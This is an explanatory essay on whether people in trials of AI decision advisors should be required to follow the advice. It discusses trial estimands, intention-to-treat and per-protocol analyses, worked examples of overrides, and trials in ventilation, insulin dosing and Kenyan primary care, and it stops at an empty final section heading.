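# Should People Be Required to Follow an AI Advisor's Advice When It Is Tested?

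## What a trial of an AI advisor can measure

An AI advisor is a system that recommends a decision which a person then makes. Researchers have tested such systems most in medicine, where they help radiologists read scans, detect weak hearts from electrocardiograms and recognise seizures in newborn babies. More recently, general-purpose language models have been used to suggest diagnoses. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. In such high-stakes work, the person usually makes the final decision.

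Anyone designing a trial of an advisor has to decide whether people can overrule it during the trial. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an alert for a dangerous infection saves lives. If doctors must start treatment whenever the alert fires, the result depends mainly on how good the alerts are. If doctors can choose whether to treat, the result also depends on how they respond to the alerts, and even an excellent alert will look useless if nobody trusts it. Both measurements are sound, but readers can't tell which one the researchers made if a report says only that "the advisor improved survival" or "the advisor had no effect."

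### From assignment to outcome

In a drug trial, researchers measure the health of the patient who takes the drug, whereas an AI advisor gives its advice to someone else, such as the patient's physician. Wang and Baiocchi treat this as one of the main differences between testing advice and testing drugs. Researchers assign a case, or a doctor, to have the advisor or to go without. The advisor produces a recommendation, the person makes a decision, and the decision has consequences for the patient. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the advice can affect the patient only through the decision, which seems reasonable for most software because an alert on a screen has no direct effect on the patient's health.

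The chain from advice to decision to health can fail at more than one place. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, point out that a model that predicts well need not improve decisions, let alone health. They had seen the chain fail between decision and health in a trial at their own hospital in Utrecht, with 79 anaesthesia physicians and more than 12,000 surgical patients. One group of doctors saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after the operation. Those doctors gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea and vomiting. The chain can also fail earlier, between advice and decision. Wang and Baiocchi note that a null result sometimes means that a tool delivers its help badly, and is then little evidence about whether the help was worth having.

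To find out where the chain failed, researchers need to know what the advisor recommended even when nobody saw the advice. They can run it in the control group and have the software record each recommendation without displaying it. Because matching the advice is weak evidence of being influenced by it, they need this record to see how often people match it anyway. *Compliance* here means a final decision that matches the advice, whatever the reason; a doctor who was already going to order a scan complies with a recommendation to order it. An *advice-induced change* is a decision that matches the advice and would have been different without it. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the advice, and *uptake* is how much people consult and act on advice when they don't have to.

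Designs handle this chain differently. A *standalone evaluation* stops at the advice. Researchers run the system on a set of cases and score its answers, without anyone making a decision. This measures how good the answers are, and most algorithms are first tested this way.

A *mandated-compliance trial* runs the whole chain but fixes the step from advice to decision. People assigned to the advisor must act on its advice, apart from stated safety exceptions. The trial estimates what happens when people do as the system recommends. If everyone complies and the researchers score only whether each decision was correct, they will get the same figure as a standalone evaluation on the same cases. The trial can add to that evaluation by measuring what happens after the decision. This matters because an answer key can exist for whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but not for whether a particular patient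 should go home tonight. The direct way to learn what follows from the advised decision is to have somebody take it.

In a *discretionary trial*, people assigned to the advisor see its advice and may accept, adapt or ignore it. The trial measures the effect of giving people the advisor, which depends partly on their trust, haste, expertise and stubbornness.

### Defining the effect

A study's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The fullest official account of estimands is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. The addendum tells researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial, because a design that suits one estimand may not suit another. They must also state how they will handle "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment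 begins and change what the measurements mean, such as a patient stopping the drug. In a trial of an AI advisor, the obvious counterpart is a person overriding the advice.

Researchers can handle an override in two ways under this scheme. Under what ICH calls a treatment policy strategy, they count the outcome whether or not the override occurred, so overrides are part of what is being tested. A discretionary trial fits this strategy. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate the outcome that would have followed without the override, and a mandated-compliance trial tries to produce that outcome. ICH calls the effect "if all subjects had been able to continue" with a treatment ill-defined until somebody describes the conditions under which they would have continued. The effect "if doctors had always followed the advice" has the same problem, since doctors might follow it because the evidence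 persuaded them, because they were ordered to, or because they were too busy to think. A mandate at least specifies that they were ordered to.

Published trials do not always make their estimand clear. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, describes estimands but does not require them, because the guideline's developers could not reach consensus on including them.

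The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference in outcomes between groups as assigned, regardless of what people then did. In its 1998 guidance on trial statistics, the FDA, the American drug regulator, says researchers should follow, assess and analyse all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they complied. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, and dropping people afterwards can undo that. Researchers can use this analysis with either trial design. It measures the effect of access to the advisor in a discretionary trial, and the effect of an order to comply, including the safety exceptions and any disobedience, in a mandated-compliance trial.

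Non-compliance generally shrinks an intention-to-treat effect, as the FDA observes. This makes it harder to show that an advisor beats ordinary practice, but easier to show that it does no worse. Doctors who ignore a bad advisor will get much the same results as doctors who never had it, so a trial that lets doctors ignore the advice may find no harm only because they ignored it.

A *per-protocol analysis* keeps only the cases that went as the trial protocol specified. The temptation to run one on a discretionary trial is strong, since it seems to offer a mandated-compliance result for free: look at the cases where people followed the advice and see how those turned out. The FDA warns that the bias "may be severe", because whether people adhere may be related both to the treatment and to the outcome. ICH doubts that any relevant estimand need correspond to such an analysis at all. Some of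 the confusion is verbal. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* separates the per-protocol *effect*, meaning the effect of adhering to the treatment as the protocol specifies, from the per-protocol *analysis set*, meaning the participants who remain after the others have gone. It is reasonable to want the effect, but comparing the people who remain is a biased way to get it. (The complier average causal effect, the effect of advice in the cases where seeing it changed the decision to match it, is a different target again.)

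### Whether it can work and whether it helps

Researchers who run clinical trials had this argument long before AI advisors existed. In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that most trials of treatments were badly formulated because their designers had not noticed that a trial could address either of two different problems. An *explanatory* trial is "aimed at understanding" and compares strictly defined treatments under conditions likely to reveal any difference. A *pragmatic* trial is "aimed at decision" and compares treatments as people will really use them, lapses included. In *Making trials matter*, Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) say that explanatory trials test whether an intervention can work, and pragmatic trials test whether it does work in normal practice. Of the differences they list, the most important for AI advisors is that explanatory trials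 enforce the intervention strictly and monitor adherence closely, while pragmatic trials let people apply it as flexibly as they normally would.

Zwarenstein (2016), in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, retells an example from Schwartz and Lellouch. Suppose that a drug, taken for 30 days before radiotherapy, might make a tumour more sensitive to it. To learn whether it does, researchers should also delay radiotherapy by 30 days in the comparison group, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. If they want to learn which treatment a patient should have, they should give the comparison group radiotherapy at once, as a patient who declined the drug would receive it. The drug could succeed in the first trial and fail in the second if the delay does more harm than the added sensitivity does good. No trial with two groups can answer both questions, but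 *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* notes that a trial with three groups could.

As a first approximation, the mandated-compliance trial is explanatory and the discretionary trial is pragmatic, but the distinction is a matter of degree. To check a trial's design against its purpose, trialists use a tool called PRECIS to rate it on ten dimensions, only two of which concern how closely researchers police compliance. A mandated-compliance trial could still take ordinary doctors and unselected patients on a busy ward and be pragmatic in nearly every other respect.

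A trial is pragmatic to the extent that it resembles the intended use. If a hospital plans to require doctors to follow the advice after the trial, the trial that requires compliance is the pragmatic one, and the trial that leaves doctors free is artificial. So a designer needs to know what rules will govern the advisor's use to tell which trial bears on the decision to adopt it.

### A worked example

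A made-up example shows how far the results can diverge. A person and an advisor separately decide 1,000 cases, each with one right option and one wrong one. They agree on 700 cases and are right in 630 of them. They disagree on the other 300, so exactly one of them is right each time. The advisor is right in 220 of these cases and the person in 80.

The person alone therefore gets 630 + 80 = 710 decisions right. Under mandated compliance, the advisor's view prevails in every disagreement, and the total is 630 + 220 = 850. With discretion, the total depends on which advice the person accepts. Suppose that in disagreements a sceptical person accepts 50% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. This person gets 110 decisions right by accepting good advice and 56 by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 630 + 110 + 56 = 796. A more discerning person, who accepts 95% of the good advice and 40% of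 the bad, gets 630 + 209 + 48 = 887.

| Arrangement | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 710 |
| Mandated compliance | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Discretion, accepting 50% of good advice and 30% of bad | 56 | 110 | 796 |
| Discretion, accepting 95% of good advice and 40% of bad | 48 | 11 | 887 |

The override columns explain the totals. Write *G* for the number of disagreements in which the advice is good and *B* for the number in which it is bad, and let the person accept a share *g* of the good advice and a share *b* of the bad. Discretion gives 630 + *gG* + (1 − *b*)*B* right decisions and mandated compliance gives 630 + *G*. Subtracting,

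discretion − compliance = (1 − *b*)*B* − (1 − *g*)*G*.

The first term is the number of correct overrides, where the person rejects bad advice, and the second is the number of mistaken overrides, where the person rejects good advice. Discretion gives better results than compliance exactly when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. The difference is 56 − 110 = −54 for the sceptical person and 48 − 11 = +37 for the discerning person.

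This can happen even when the person is less accurate than the advisor. Here the person alone is right 71% of the time and the advisor 85%, and the discerning person still improves the result. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Somebody who overrides at random, rejecting good and bad advice at the same rate, will always do worse than mandated compliance in this example, because good advice is much more common in the disagreements. The margin for error is also small. A person who catches 60% of the bad advice, as the discerning one does, will do worse than mandated compliance if they also reject 22% of the good.

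A mandated-compliance trial of this advisor would show a gain of 14 percentage points over the person alone. A discretionary trial would show a gain of 8.6 points with the sceptical person and 17.7 with the discerning one, so a reader who had only the mandated-compliance result could not tell whether free choice would do better or worse. A discretionary result also doesn't reveal the quality of the advice. Somebody who never looks at the advice gets 710 cases right, and so does somebody who accepts 20% of the good advice and 55% of the bad, because 44 gains cancel 44 losses. A trial that recorded only outcomes would show the same null result for both, even though the first person needs a reason to look at the advice and the second needs better judgement.

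A per-protocol analysis of the same example would be misleading. In the sceptical person's 1,000 cases, 834 final decisions match the advice, made up of the 700 agreements and 134 decisions changed by the advice. Of these 834 decisions, 740 (88.7%) are right, compared with 71% for the person alone, so the advice appears to add nearly 18 percentage points. Access actually added 8.6, and full compliance would add 14. The estimate is too high because the analysis excludes only disagreements, where the advice is less reliable, and excludes a larger share of the bad advice than of the good. If the researchers also filter the control group, using silently recorded advice to keep only the cases where the unaided decision happened to match, only the 700 agreements remain. Of those, 90% are right, so the advice appears to do slight harm.

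All these totals assume that advice matters only where person and advisor disagree. But a matching recommendation might lead a doctor to stop looking too soon, and months of using an advisor might change how the doctor judges cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of their 274 trials dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Such effects would change the 630, and therefore the comparison between the person alone and the person with advice. The override condition would still hold because it follows from counting errors. However advice affects people's thinking, their final decisions can be more accurate than the advice only if they correct its errors more often than they mistakenly override it when it is right. This condition treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed cancer is far worse than a needless biopsy, the harm that overrides prevent has to be compared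 with the harm they cause, and a person who makes more mistaken overrides than correct ones may still prevent more harm than they cause.

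## The case for requiring people to follow the advice

Patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, depend on a ventilator whose settings staff must keep adjusting. Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a ... decision support system*, tested a system that recommends adjustments from a mathematical model of each patient's lungs. They attached it to 95 patients in Britain, France and Austria and switched the advice on for about half, chosen at random. Staff could ignore the advice. The advice had no clear effect on the main outcome, driving pressure, which measures the strain each breath puts on the lungs. Driving pressure was 0.34 cm of water lower with the advice (95% confidence interval from 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher).

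This has at least two possible explanations. The units may already have been ventilating patients about as well as the system could, which Patel and colleagues think possible. Or the advice may have been better than usual care, but staff followed too little of it. They typically acted on between 44% and 66% of the recommendations within two hours, depending on the setting, and the trial ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had little time for a new device. Patel and colleagues accept that the low uptake limits what their results can show. The main argument for requiring staff to follow the advice is that a null result would then be much harder to blame on unused advice.

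### How unused advice shrinks an effect

Suppose that following an advisor every time would raise the share of patients who recover from 50% to 60%, but doctors act on a random 45% of its recommendations, and the other patients fare as they would have without it. The recovery rate then rises by an average of 10 percentage points among 45% of patients and stays the same among the rest, so the trial will show an effect of about 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 percentage points.

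Detecting a smaller effect requires a much larger trial, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. An effect half the size takes about four times as many patients to detect, and 45% uptake raises the number by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.45², or 4.9. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), researchers would need about 385 patients in each group with full compliance and about 1,930 with 45% uptake. If they recruited 385 per group because they expected everyone to comply, but uptake was 45%, they would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting the benefit.

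| Share of advice acted on, at random | Effect the trial will find | Patients needed, relative to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 1 |
| 94% | 9.4 points | 1.1 |
| 60% | 6 points | 2.8 |
| 45% | 4.5 points | 4.9 |
| 20% | 2 points | 25 |

This arithmetic assumes that people ignore advice at random, which they rarely do. The sceptical person in the earlier example disagreed with the advisor in 300 cases and accepted its advice in 134 of them, which is also 45%. Full compliance gained 14 points, so accepting 45% of the advice at random would have gained 6.3. The sceptical person gained 8.6 by accepting a larger share of the good advice than of the bad. Another person could also accept the advice in 134 cases but gain only 4.2, by taking 88 of the 220 good recommendations and 46 of the 80 bad ones. Dividing each gain by the uptake, to undo the dilution, gives 19 points for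 the sceptical person and 9 for the other, although both received the same advice.

Hospital staff can be very selective about which advice they follow. Henderson, Crapo and colleagues (1992), in *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation*, studied a Salt Lake City hospital where a computer gave staff specific instructions for managing patients' oxygen, such as to raise the oxygen in the air supply from 50% to 60%. A team of 14 physicians and nurses had first written the rules on paper, and Henderson and colleagues called an instruction correct if it matched the paper version. In a sample of 2,637 instructions, staff followed 97.5% of the correct ones and 27.3% of the incorrect ones. An incorrect instruction was not necessarily bad for the patient, but the most common cause was missing or out-of-date data, and staff had learned to recognise instructions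 based on bad data.

Non-compliance can also depend on which trial group a patient is in. *Performance of an Electronic Decision Support System as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Hirshberg, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) examined a trial that compared two blood-sugar targets in critically ill children, with a computer recommending insulin doses for both groups. Staff followed a median of 99.5% of recommendations per child. Compliance fell below 90% for only 30 of 658 children, but 80% of those 30 had the lower target, compared with 48% of the others. Staff may have been more wary of insulin when the target was low. Dropping those 30 children from the analysis would have removed about four times as many from the lower-target group as from the other.

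### Making the intervention repeatable

The Salt Lake City protocols began as a way to keep a different trial fair. In the late 1980s the hospital was comparing ordinary ventilation with a treatment that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body. The investigators worried that staff would take more interest in the patients on the new machine and give them better care in other ways, so they wrote detailed rules for managing oxygen and applied them to both groups.

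Alan Morris, one of the physicians behind those protocols, has since extended this argument to medical research in general. Morris, Stagg and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols*, call a decision replicable when different clinicians with the same information about a patient would make the same decision and carry it out in the same way. Many decision aids standardise only what doctors are told. If a tool tells doctors to bring a patient's long-term blood sugar down to normal, they can all agree with it and still prescribe different drugs at different doses. A trial of such a tool therefore doesn't show exactly what succeeded or failed, so other hospitals can't tell exactly what to copy if it worked. Morris and colleagues add that a larger trial won't fix this if the variation is systematic, because extra patients average out only random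 error.

This argument is strong when the aim is to learn about the advice, but it doesn't show that nothing involving human choice can be replicated. Although surgeons differ, researchers can repeat a trial of an operation with other surgeons and compare the averages. They need enough surgeons to do this, and the result applies to the operation as performed by similar surgeons. Requiring people to follow the advice removes most of that dependence on the users, so a second hospital that imposes the same rules on similar patients has better reason to expect the same result.

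The most important test of the ventilator protocols was a trial at ten American medical centres. In *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation*, East, Heermann and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned 200 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome to treatment with or without the computerised protocols. The computer issued 38,546 instructions, and staff followed 94% of them. Patients in the protocol group had less organ dysfunction (p = 0.04) and much less lung injury from overinflation (p < 0.001). Survival and time in intensive care did not differ significantly.

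Since 94% of the instructions were followed, unused advice is unlikely to explain why the trial found no survival benefit, but chance may well. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a trial with 100 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the advice cuts the death rate to about 22%. Few treatments do that, so the protocols could have saved a worthwhile number of lives without a detectable difference in this trial. Requiring compliance avoids the loss of statistical power shown in the table above, but a trial can still be too small to detect a realistic benefit.

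It is also unclear how much of the compliance came from enforcement. Compliance rose as the advice got better. Henderson and colleagues found that staff followed 64% of instructions for the first eight patients, when 71.5% were correct, and 92% for the next 72, when 93% were correct. Morris and colleagues attribute the compliance to the detail of the instructions, and estimate that clinicians follow 15–40% of ordinary guidelines and about 95% of detailed computer protocols. But the system that Patel and colleagues tested also recommended specific settings, and staff ignored a large share of them. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* reports a similar figure from 13 American intensive care units, where clinicians carried out 48% of a ventilation tool's recommendations within two hours. Salt Lake City had more than detailed instructions, because the physicians there had agreed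 to the rules in advance. Henderson and colleagues describe getting that agreement, and the commitment to act on it, as the major problem in creating the protocols.

### How strictly to enforce

Under the strictest mandate, people carry out the advice exactly as written, without using their own judgement. This suits tests of a system that may later act alone. If people correct its mistakes during the test, the results will include the effect of corrections that nobody would make if the system ran on its own.

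OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study of this kind. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether the language model GPT-5 could improve a standard method for copying DNA, using a harmless experimental system. In the main part of the study, the model proposed eight to ten variations of the method in each of five rounds. Scientists carried them out and reported the results, which the model used to make its next proposals. The prompts were fixed, and people could answer the model's questions but not suggest ideas. The best combination of changes made the method 79 times as efficient as the original version.

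OpenAI excluded human input "to purely measure model capabilities", which probably affected what the scientists tried. One of the most effective changes involved a way of handling the material that biologists generally avoid. Scientists who were free to reject proposals might well have rejected that one, and the study would have missed much of the gain. This is a guess, since OpenAI did not run a version in which scientists could choose. But when experts can reject advice in a trial, we learn least about the advisor from the advice they reject, because nobody finds out whether the experts were right.

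The 79-fold figure compares the final method with the original method. No group of scientists tried to improve the original without GPT-5, so the study does not show how much the model adds to what a biologist can do. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI called the result a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough. Strict enforcement may even have held the system back. According to OpenAI, the fixed prompts kept the model looking for new ideas when it could have been refining its best ones. The laboratory also didn't follow the advice to the letter, because it postponed proposals that needed materials it didn't have. Still, there is a real prospect of the system working with fewer people. When a robot ran the original method and one of GPT-5's early variations, it measured a 2.1-fold improvement, close to the 2.4-fold improvement that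 people had measured, although the robot's absolute yields were about ten times lower.

A hospital can rarely go this far. A more practical mandate is a protocol that staff agree to follow except in stated circumstances, sometimes with an observer in the room to notice departures and remind people of the rules. The observer makes the test of the advice cleaner, but also adds something that an ordinary ward doesn't have, and staff may work more carefully in other ways when someone is watching. (A later section compares blood-pressure trials that enforced the same tool's advice to different degrees.)

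Software can do some of the observer's work. *A Quality Initiative Reducing Adverse Outcomes in Pediatric Patients with DKA* describes a hospital that wanted staff to check the blood sugar of children on continuous insulin shortly before moving them out of the emergency department. The hospital began with an on-screen reminder, then steered staff towards a standard set of orders, and finally had the software block admission until someone ordered the check. Compliance rose from 56% to over 90%, and the reminder was the least effective step. Blocking admission works for a simple task that almost every patient needs, but it would be dangerous for advice that is sometimes wrong, unless staff could quickly override it.

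The mildest form of enforcement lets people refuse advice but makes them give a reason, which makes accepting easier. A trial of 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes came close to this (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*). Physicians reviewed and confirmed each dose that the AI recommended, and the researchers recorded any deviations. The physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target blood-sugar range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior physicians chose, which met the trial's standard for showing that the AI was no worse. Because physicians departed from only eight recommendations, low uptake can't explain that result. However, the high adoption rate doesn't show that the AI changed many decisions. It had performed about as well as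 senior physicians in earlier tests on past cases, so the doctors may often have confirmed doses close to those they would have chosen anyway.

### Whether a doctor can be told to comply

The obvious ethical objection is that a doctor who believes a recommendation will harm a patient should not carry it out, even if the doctor has signed up to a trial. One answer is that the doctor may be mistaken, and that researchers run the trial because nobody yet knows whether the doctor or the advisor is right more often. That justifies assigning patients to the advisor at random, but not overruling the doctor in a particular case, because the doctor may know something the advisor doesn't. This happened routinely in Salt Lake City, whenever the computer based an instruction on an out-of-date measurement.

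A better answer is to settle most of the disagreements before the trial starts. Henderson and colleagues write that physicians had to give up approaches that were "a matter of style" and accept a common standard. Many differences between doctors are matters of style, and asking a doctor to drop a habit during a trial wrongs nobody. Each instruction also called for only a small change, so staff had little reason to object. But this approach only works if doctors can read the rules in advance. Nobody can read everything a language model might recommend, so doctors who agree to follow one are agreeing to advice they haven't seen.

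Such trials therefore need safety exceptions. Henderson and colleagues allowed staff to override an instruction if the protocol did not cover the problem, if the patient was unstable and needed help at once, or if a clinician thought there was a medical justification for challenging it. The last exception could cover any sincere disagreement, so on paper staff were free to choose, but they seldom used it. After the first eight patients, they departed from a correct instruction only 99 times in 19,455. The whole team discussed and resolved any physician's challenge to the protocol's logic, which probably discouraged casual refusals. The ethical objection therefore rules out an absolute mandate in medicine, but not one that people can break for a reason they are prepared to defend.

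Exceptions change what the trial measures. In the earlier example, full compliance produced 850 right decisions in 1,000. Suppose the person may refuse advice that looks dangerous, and does so 30 times. The total rises to 868 if the advice was wrong in 24 of those cases, and falls to 840 if it was wrong in only 10. Thirty exceptions cannot change the total by more than 30, so a trial with few exceptions closely estimates the result under full compliance.

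Researchers can work out these limits even when they don't know how the refused advice would have turned out. In the trial with 868 right decisions, the person was right in 24 of the 30 exceptions, so the other 970 cases supplied 844. Full compliance would have produced between 844 right decisions, if all the refused advice was wrong, and 874, if all of it was right. The person gets 710 right alone, so following the advice every time would have raised accuracy by between 13.4 and 16.4 percentage points.

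These limits are reassuring only if all errors are about equally bad. People invoke safety exceptions when the stakes look highest, so a few refusals can prevent most of the harm an advisor would do. Suppose an advisor's recommendation would kill one patient in 200 and doctors catch every such case. A trial with 1,000 patients would record no deaths from the advice, while the same system acting alone would have killed five people.

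Safety exceptions are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use mandated compliance to prepare a system to run on its own, because a trial that allows them tests the advice together with a human veto. That is the right test for a hospital that plans to keep the veto. To learn what the system would do alone, researchers have to record every refused recommendation and have independent experts judge what would have happened if staff had followed it. There may be many refusals. In the sample that Henderson and colleagues examined, the computer issued 300 instructions that its designers had not intended, about one in nine of the total, and staff stopped 218 of them. Patel and colleagues also say that if their system were ever to control a ventilator directly, researchers would first need to analyse why clinicians had disagreed with it.

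## The case for leaving people free to ignore the advice

How well an AI advisor works in a hospital depends partly on staff habits, such as which pop-ups they dismiss without reading. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, call the interactions between an AI system, its users and its setting "defining components" of how effective it can be. If a hospital will let its staff disagree with the tool, a trial that requires them to follow it doesn't test the tool as the hospital will use it.

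The AI Consult advisor at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, shows how much those interactions matter. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which gave clinicians feedback from a language model when they clicked a button. Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses better than neutral and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

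Penda therefore changed how the advice reached clinicians. The second version runs in the background and checks the notes each time a clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or leave, and a red pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician can then carry on without changing anything. Timing mattered a lot, because if the tool commented only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. In a trial with compulsory compliance, clinicians would have reversed it anyway, and the problem would not have appeared in the results.

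### Overrides as a safeguard

The freedom to override also helps make such a tool safe to use. Korom and colleagues say that Penda's leaders were confident enough to try a general-purpose language model in live consultations partly because clinicians made every final decision. Nobody can vet all of a language model's advice in advance, so a hospital relies on clinicians to catch its mistakes and needs to know how well the model and the clinicians work together.

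Some advice is also harmless but not worth following. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a Penda clinic, says that only about half of the tool's recommendations help her, although the others are seldom wrong. One that helped was a yellow alert about the fast heart rate of a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. A mandate would make her spend time on the unhelpful half as well, in a clinic where her team may see five or six patients an hour.

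Patients can be harmed when clinicians are free to ignore good advice. During the study that Korom and colleagues report, Penda received 12 patient safety reports. Reviewers found no case in which the advice had caused harm, but they found three in which clinicians had the tool and would probably have prevented or reduced harm by following it. One concerned a baby who died. That case came early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably, so the clinician may never have seen the warnings. Safety reports also tend to miss the benefits of this freedom, because a clinician who rejects bad advice seldom leaves anything to report.

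### The trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a discretionary trial of the second version of AI Consult at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They randomised clinicians rather than patients because someone who has seen the advice for one patient may treat the next patient differently. The tool ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers added no incentives to use its suggestions.

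The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

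Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or about 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. The interval includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

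The two sets of figures point in opposite directions. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool, while NPR reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. The raw percentages appear in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, one of the institutions involved.

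This probably happened because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic treated 1,088 patients from the AI group but only 401 from the control group, while another treated 90 from the AI group and 585 from the control group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw difference between the groups partly reflects differences between clinics. The example below uses the real numbers of patients but invented numbers of failures. It assumes that, without the tool, treatment fails for 7% of patients at the busiest clinic and 1.5% elsewhere, and that the tool prevents a quarter of failures at every clinic.

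| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest clinic | 57 of 1,088 (5.2%) | 28 of 401 (7.0%) |
| Other 15 clinics | 41 of 3,605 (1.1%) | 64 of 4,253 (1.5%) |
| All clinics | 98 of 4,693 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,654 (2.0%) |

The tool helps at every clinic in this example, yet the AI group has more failures overall because more of its patients went to the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment reduces the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

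The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but it relies heavily on the statistical model, because 196 failures among 103 clinicians is an average of fewer than two each. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is much weaker evidence than 14 separate trials with the same result would be.

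### What the clinicians did with the advice

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, or 91.8% in total. It rated 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions about whether to follow it justified in 28.4% of cases and unjustified in the rest.

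Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified choices came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Most of the advice was good, so the panel probably objected mainly to the parts clinicians left out. A clinician might drop an unnecessary antibiotic as advised but not order the recommended test.

These figures are the best argument in the trial for making clinicians follow the advice. They cover only red alerts, and the panel may have missed good reasons that the clinicians didn't write down. In a survey by Korom and colleagues, clinicians asked for advice that took account of which drugs were available locally, and one complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting everything. But such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases, and Penda might well get better results if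 it pressed its staff harder to follow the advice. That concerns how Penda should use the tool, though, and a hospital that plans to leave its staff free still needs to know what they will do with the advice.

Agweyu and colleagues also report a per-protocol analysis, which gave the same odds ratio of 0.77. In this trial, "per protocol" referred to which clinician saw the patient. The analysis was meant to exclude patients treated by a clinician from the other group, and it removed 33 patients from the control group and none from the AI group. A clinician who dismissed every alert would still be included, so we can't infer from this result what would have happened if everyone had followed the advice.

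### Why researchers compare the groups as assigned

Because the software records every response, researchers can easily sort cases by whether people heeded the advice, but comparing those cases can mislead. In Korom and colleagues' data, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment still unresolved, compared with 34% of visits that ended with a green tick. These figures include visits by control-group clinicians, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them, so much of the gap may reflect the tool's ability to detect poor treatment rather than the effect of heeding its alerts. When Korom and colleagues compared the groups as assigned, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors.

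Sorting by clinician has a similar problem. By the end of that study, the clinicians who responded best to red alerts left almost none unresolved, while those who responded worst were getting worse, perhaps because they had lost interest. Removing the uninterested clinicians from the AI group would make it keener than the control group, which would still include such clinicians. The keen clinicians might have made fewer errors even without the tool.

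An intention-to-treat analysis includes the uninterested clinicians, so it preserves the protection of random assignment. It also matches the decision hospital managers face, since they can choose whether to install an advisor but can't limit it to the visits in which somebody will listen.

The protection depends on how well patients are followed up. Agweyu and colleagues left 254 patients out of their main analysis because more than one clinician from the same group had seen them, and lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These numbers are small compared with 9,347 patients, but there were only 196 failures, so these patients' outcomes could have affected the result.

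### How much the null result leaves open

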